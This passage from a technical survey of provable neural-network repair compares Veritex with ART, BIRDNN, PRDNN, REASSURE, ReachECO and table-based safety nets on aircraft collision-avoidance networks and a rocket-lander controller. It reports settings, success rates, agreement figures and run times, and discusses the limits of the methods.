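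The 2021 preprint adds the corrected corners to the training set as new examples, along with corners of safe pieces and their existing outputs, and then trains in the usual way, without a separate distance loss. Its repair loop stops only when the network is safe and performs well enough. In the preprint's aircraft experiment, the accuracy threshold was 93 percent, and the original networks were more than 94 percent accurate. The conference version stops as soon as the network is safe, so its users must check performance themselves.

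### Repairing a reinforcement-learning controller

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so there is no list of correct outputs to train on. Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one would satisfy the property but might make the controller land a rocket poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore replace this correction step with a penalty for such controllers.

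They use deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as thrust. DDPG trains an actor network, which outputs an action, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from it. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated reward. Veritex analyses and repairs the actor because it is the controller.

Each round again begins with the exact analysis. The corners of the unsafe pieces are now states of the rocket in which the actor chooses a forbidden action. The program runs one episode, a simulated landing, from each of these states. Each time the actor chooses a forbidden action, the actor receives a penalty equal to the lowest reward from its original training (−30 in the preprint's experiment). The program stores every step and trains on a random mixture of these steps and steps from the original training.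 The rounds continue until the analysis finds no unsafe states. The preprint again adds a performance condition, which allows the average reward to fall by at most 20 percent.

The rocket controllers have five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, followed by a tanh that the exact analysis can leave out. One property forbids an engine angle φ ≥ 0 combined with a side thrust F_S ≥ 0. Since φ = 15° × tanh(y₂) and F_S = tanh(y₃), this is the same as forbidding y₂ ≥ 0 combined with y₃ ≥ 0. Other limits on a single output can be converted in the same way because tanh always increases. For example, an angle of at least 5° corresponds to y₂ ≥ 0.35. A limit on the sum of two outputs generally can't be handled this way, because its boundary would not be flat in terms of y₂ and y₃.

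The resulting guarantee covers only the range of states that the original controller explored during training. The preprint uses this range because the exact analysis needs finite bounds on every input, and some of the rocket's inputs, such as its speed, have no natural bounds.

The properties also concern one action at a time. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) place Yang and colleagues' method among those that repair single steps. They give the example of a car that has not yet hit anything but is going too fast to brake before an obstacle, so no available action will keep it safe. Similarly, a repaired rocket controller will not steer the wrong way in the states its properties cover, but this does not prove that the rocket will stay upright.

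### Settings

The conference paper used these settings:

| | Plain repair | Minimal repair | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None | Training data | Stored experience |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.0001 (actor), 0.001 (critic) |
| Weights (α, β) | None | (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2) | None |
| Training per round | 200 epochs | 200 epochs | One episode per unsafe corner |

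The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Yang and colleagues recommend a small learning rate for plain repair, because only the unsafe corners guide the training and large steps could damage behaviour that is already safe.

Yang and colleagues ran minimal repair on each network with all six combinations of two learning rates and three pairs of the weights α and β, then kept the best result. A user who does the same should choose among the results using different data from those used for the final test. If violations persist, the natural change is to raise α, which puts more emphasis on safety, while a higher β helps if the repaired network has lost too much accuracy.

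Plain repair is the better starting point. It takes one run and no data, and Yang and colleagues found only a trivial difference in accuracy between the two versions.

To run a repair, the user writes a short Python script. According to the *Veritex* README, the script builds a `REPAIR` object, sets the retraining parameters and calls either `repair_model_classification` or `repair_model_regular`. The repository's ACAS Xu script, `repair_nnets.py`, can serve as a template.

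### Signs of trouble

Large input boxes can exhaust the computer's memory. The hardest ACAS Xu networks to repair are N₁,₉ and N₂,₉, whose properties 7 and 8 cover large boxes. The README asks for at least 32 gigabytes to repair the other 33 unsafe networks and specifies a 384-gigabyte machine for all 35. Less memory can be enough for the two hard networks. The conference experiments repaired both on a machine with 128 gigabytes, and Liang and colleagues repaired N₂,₉ with Veritex on a 16-gigabyte machine, although N₁,₉ exceeded their three-hour limit. They found that computing the exact output sets took most of the time. Every round of repair repeats that computation, so it is worth checking the time and memory use of one exact analysis before starting.

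Fixing one property can break another. This happened occasionally with the rocket controllers, whose two properties require opposite reactions to leaning left and leaning right. Only 12 degrees of tilt separate the two input boxes, so a change in one may easily spread to the other, according to the preprint. The problem did not occur in the preprint's aircraft experiment, where the boxes were farther apart. Veritex checks every property in each round, so it detects the new violation, but the repair may alternate between fixing one property and fixing the other. If two boxes share an input for which the properties require incompatible outputs, no network can satisfy both, and the user has to change the properties.

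The repairs in the preprint took 2 to 14 rounds, and most took no more than 4. If a similar network is still unsafe after several dozen rounds, the repair has probably stalled. The user can then check whether the unsafe set is still shrinking. If it isn't, they can change the learning rate or add interior points to the loss.

According to the README, repeated repairs may also produce different safe networks. Across five repairs of one rocket controller, the change in average reward ranged from −16.5 to +8.5 percent. A proof of safety applies only to the network that Veritex analysed, so users should keep that file, test its performance and verify it again after any conversion or further training. A second verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, can independently check the result.

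## Judging a repaired network

A repaired network is worth using if it satisfies all its properties, still does its job well, behaves much as before on other inputs, and did not take too long to produce. Veritex proves only that the properties hold. The evidence on the other three criteria comes from experiments on small controllers for aircraft and rockets.

### Success and agreement on ACAS Xu

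In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues repaired the 35 ACAS Xu networks they had found unsafe. They compared Veritex's plain and minimal repair with ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), a 2020 method that trains a network until an over-approximation of its reachable set is safe. A second version of ART tightens the over-approximation.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
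|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Veritex, plain repair | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Veritex, minimal repair | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

These percentages, which Yang and colleagues call accuracy, measure agreement with the original network. The experimenters did not have the original training data, so they drew 5,000 test inputs at random and treated the unrepaired network's advice as correct. After plain repair, the advice differed on 13 of the 5,000 inputs on average, compared with about 257 for ART. Minimal repair agreed with the original network on only four or five more inputs than plain repair, and its figures are the best of six settings for each network.

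Agreement is a reasonable measure here because nearly all the violations are of property 2, and a repair can fix those without changing the advice. It is less suitable for properties 7 and 8, where a successful repair has to change the advice on every unsafe input.

A random sample is also likely to miss small but critical regions. HorizontalCAS, a close relative of ACAS Xu, has a property for an intruder straight ahead at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The property's input box fills about one part in 80 million of the input space, so 5,000 random inputs will almost certainly all fall outside it. A network could therefore score 100 percent even if its behavior had changed completely in the encounters where bad advice is most dangerous.

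Yang and colleagues suggest that ART loses accuracy because its over-approximation gives a wrong estimate of how far the outputs are from safety. ART did better with refinement, which supports this. However, Veritex and ART also use different losses, and ART ran with its default settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exact analysis. During repair, ART's agreement fell sharply at first, in some cases below 20 percent, and then recovered, while the plot for Veritex shows agreement staying between 98.5 and 100 percent.

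### Changes in the reachable set

Yang and colleagues also compared the reachable sets of network N₂,₁, which violates property 2, before and after repair. The sets have five dimensions, so they plotted two outputs at a time. Both Veritex and ART removed the unsafe part, but Veritex left the rest of the set almost unchanged, while ART altered its shape.

Veritex's repair most visibly changed the plot of y₁ (clear of conflict) against y₅ (strong right). In most of the violations, y₁ was the highest score and y₅ the second highest, so the smallest correction changes only these two scores.

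The original N₂,₁ already satisfied properties 3 and 4, so its outputs for those properties did not need repair. Veritex barely changed them, but ART changed the whole reachable set for both properties.

These plots cover the inputs that matter most for safety, which the random test largely misses. But two networks can have the same reachable set and still respond differently to the same input. For example, moving the spike in the spike network from the earlier sections from 0.51 to 0.53 leaves the reachable set at 0 to 1 but completely changes the outputs near both points.

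A stricter test would run the original and repaired networks side by side, subtract their outputs and bound the difference over a whole input box. The combined network is also a ReLU network, so a verifier can analyse it, although it has twice as many hidden units.

### Time and memory

On 33 of the 35 networks, Veritex was about as fast as ART. The other two, N₁,₉ and N₂,₉, took far longer:

| Method | 33 networks, mean | N₁,₉ | N₂,₉ |
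|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 71.4 s | 65.6 s | 71.5 s |
| ART with refinement | 89.2 s | 84.6 s | 90.4 s |
| Veritex, plain repair | 65.5 s | 7,173.2 s | 3,634.9 s |

All 35 repairs would take Veritex about 3.6 hours at these speeds, and the two hard networks account for 83 percent of that time.

The difference comes mainly from the large input boxes of properties 7 and 8, which intersect many more linear regions. Property 7, which applies to N₁,₉, covers the network's entire input range. An over-approximation can process a large box in about the same time as a small one, but the result is usually looser. A large box therefore mainly reduces ART's precision, whereas it increases the time and memory Veritex needs.

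The *Veritex* README gives similar figures of about 40 minutes for the 33 easier networks and about 280 minutes for all 35, on the 384-gigabyte server with 48 virtual processors. The two hard networks therefore add about four hours, compared with three on the 10-core desktop in the conference paper. A larger machine does not guarantee a faster repair. Published times for N₁,₉ alone range from about two to more than three hours.

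### Performance on HorizontalCAS and the rocket lander

HorizontalCAS offers a better test of performance than ACAS Xu because its training data are public, so accuracy can be measured against the correct advice in the data rather than the output of a faulty network. For the 2021 preprint of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues trained all 45 HorizontalCAS networks and checked them against three properties modelled on those of ACAS Xu. Eleven networks were unsafe, and the repair method fixed all of them.

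Accuracy rose on ten of the eleven networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points on the other. Repair also continued training on the original data, which may by itself explain the gains, so they do not show that removing violations makes a network more accurate. A fair control would give the unrepaired networks the same extra training without the safety corrections, but the preprint reports none.

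Nine of the repairs took less than a minute, but N₂,₆ took more than eight minutes and N₁,₇ took about 18. The preprint's plots for N₂,₆ show the network's reachable set growing as the unsafe part disappeared, so a repair can noticeably change the range of outputs even when accuracy improves.

In the rocket-lander experiment, Veritex repaired three controllers five times each. All 15 repairs succeeded, taking two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. Yang and colleagues then compared each repaired controller's average reward over 1,000 simulated landings with the original controller's. The reward rose in 11 cases and fell in four, with changes from −16.5 to +8.8 percent and an average gain of 2.7 percent.

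Yang and colleagues call the losses trivial, but that is hard to accept for a drop of 16.5 percent, even though it was within the preprint's limit of 20 percent. Since other repairs of the same controller increased its reward, a user could run several repairs, keep the best one, and test it on new simulated landings. That test should count crashes as well as reward, because a controller's average reward can rise even if it crashes more often.

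### Repairing the whole control loop

The rocket properties restrict single actions, so a controller that satisfies them all might still crash the rocket. ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues introduced in November 2026, instead repairs a controller together with a model of the system it controls.

ReachECO divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each. Starting from a set of initial states, it over-approximates the set of states the system can be in after each step. If that set includes a collision, ReachECO looks for a different action that avoids it. If no action helps, the mistake happened earlier, so ReachECO goes back one step and tries again. It then looks for a single controller that meets all the requirements it found, preferring one close to the original.

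Kresse and colleagues tested this on an adaptive cruise control task, in which a car must not hit the one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never collide from the chosen starting states. This took about 19 seconds per controller, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. On another task, the analysis could not certify a car controller that had shown no faults in 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The original controller may also have been safe, even though the analysis could not certify it.

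The same experiments give some support to the worry that retraining changes too much. When Kresse and colleagues retrained ReLU controllers for the cruise-control task on violations found by a verifier, the controllers' actions changed across about 48 percent of the state space. ReachECO, given the same safety information, changed actions across about 8 percent. The average size of the change was the same, so retraining spread smaller changes more widely. However, the two methods started from different kinds of controllers, and the comparison did not include Veritex.

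ReachECO cannot simply replace Veritex, because it needs a model of the system's motion and a controller that gives one fixed action throughout each cell, whereas a ReLU network's output can vary continuously. Its tests covered only systems with few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to more as the most important remaining challenge.

### Faster repair by sampling

BIRDNN, the method that Liang and colleagues published in 2023, avoids Veritex's most expensive step by retraining on sampled inputs. It gives each unsafe sample a new target output, the average of the nearest safe outputs, or the single nearest one if the average is itself unsafe. Liang and colleagues compared it with Veritex on one easy ACAS Xu network and the two hard ones:

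| Network | Veritex | BIRDNN | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | 4.96 s | 1.3 s | 73.8% |
| N₁,₉ | more than 3 hours | 174.7 s | 98.45% |
| N₂,₉ | 2,167.16 s | 87.45 s | 95.96% |

For N₁,₉, Liang and colleagues calculated the time saving from a published time of 11,250.7 seconds. With the conference paper's 7,173 seconds, the saving would still be 97.6 percent. BIRDNN scored 100 percent on the test inputs for all three networks, and Veritex did the same on the two it finished. The Veritex results also independently confirm that its repair works.

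A second version of BIRDNN is even faster on the hard networks. It finds the units whose values differ most between safe and unsafe samples and adjusts the weights of only ten of them. The repair took 16 to 17 seconds on each network and fixed all the sampled violations without breaking any sampled safe behaviour.

But BIRDNN does not prove that a network is safe. If 5,000 random inputs all pass, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.06 percent of the input space is unsafe. Any unsafe inputs could all lie in one dangerous kind of encounter. Veritex takes longer, but that time includes proving that the network has no unsafe inputs.

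Veritex's proof comes from its final analysis, not from the loss, and a zero loss in BIRDNN's retraining version covers only the samples. Liang and colleagues nonetheless classify both methods as provable repair on the condition that the loss reaches zero.

A user could repair a network with BIRDNN and then check it with a complete verifier. If the check succeeds, the result is as certain as one from Veritex. Such checks are often quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, and the winning tool decided them all. However, some of those properties were violated, and finding one violation is often easier than proving that none exists, so verifying a repaired N₁,₉ could take longer than one would expect from the competition.

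### Repairing from individual counterexamples

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between finding violations and removing them. It may never end, but a successful repair comes with a full proof that no violations remain.

In its early rounds, the search can use a falsifier, a program that looks for violations quickly but cannot prove their absence. It needs the slower verifier only once the falsifier finds nothing. Boetius and colleagues also tested falsifiers and found that they could make repair significantly faster.

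The conference paper compares Veritex only with ART, so it does not show whether the complete set of unsafe inputs produces better repairs than a few well-chosen counterexamples would.

### Provable patches

Other methods change a network in a more controlled way than retraining. PRDNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the network's weights. One copy determines which units are active, and the other computes the output. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the linear regions stay where they are and the output depends linearly on the new weights. Finding the smallest sufficient change to that layer is then a linear program, so PRDNN can guarantee that the repair ends and that the change is minimal.

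The need to compute linear regions again limits PRDNN. Boetius and colleagues describe it as limited to two-dimensional inputs, whereas ACAS Xu has five. When Liang and colleagues tried it on N₂,₉, it worked on the output layer in 20.5 seconds but hung on all the other layers, and it failed altogether on N₁,₉. The repaired network also keeps its two-copy structure, and Liang and colleagues describe converting it back into an ordinary network as largely an open problem.

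REASSURE, a 2022 method by Fu and Li, adds a small patch network that corrects the output in the faulty regions. In the cruise-control experiment by Kresse and colleagues, the repair took 88 seconds and changed the actions in only 1.2 percent of the state space. The patch added 2,350 parameters, and the verifier did not support its structure, so the patched network had no collision-avoidance guarantee. Anyone considering a patch should first check that a verifier supports the patched network, especially if the network must also satisfy other properties.

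These results all come from small networks, such as those of ACAS Xu. They do not show that provable repair over continuous input ranges would work for large image classifiers or language models.

### Keeping exact table entries

If a trusted lookup table exists, one can leave the network unchanged and store corrections for its errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point and stored the table's advice wherever a network was wrong. At run time, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and uses the network's advice unless a correction is stored there. The networks were right at 99.65 percent of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77 percent for VerticalCAS. With the corrections, the systems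 took up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes respectively, compared with at least 4 gibibytes for the table-based ACAS X system. A less accurate network would need more memory, but the system's advice would still match the table at every grid point. This guarantee covers far more behaviour than a few safety properties, but any mistake in the table remains. It also does not cover the situations between grid points, as Veritex's proofs do. An earlier design also covered those situations by verifying whole boxes of inputs and storing table entries for every box that the verifier could not confirm. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes do not carry over to the real system. For example, their horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds, and the full version would have roughly 10,000 times as many grid points per network.
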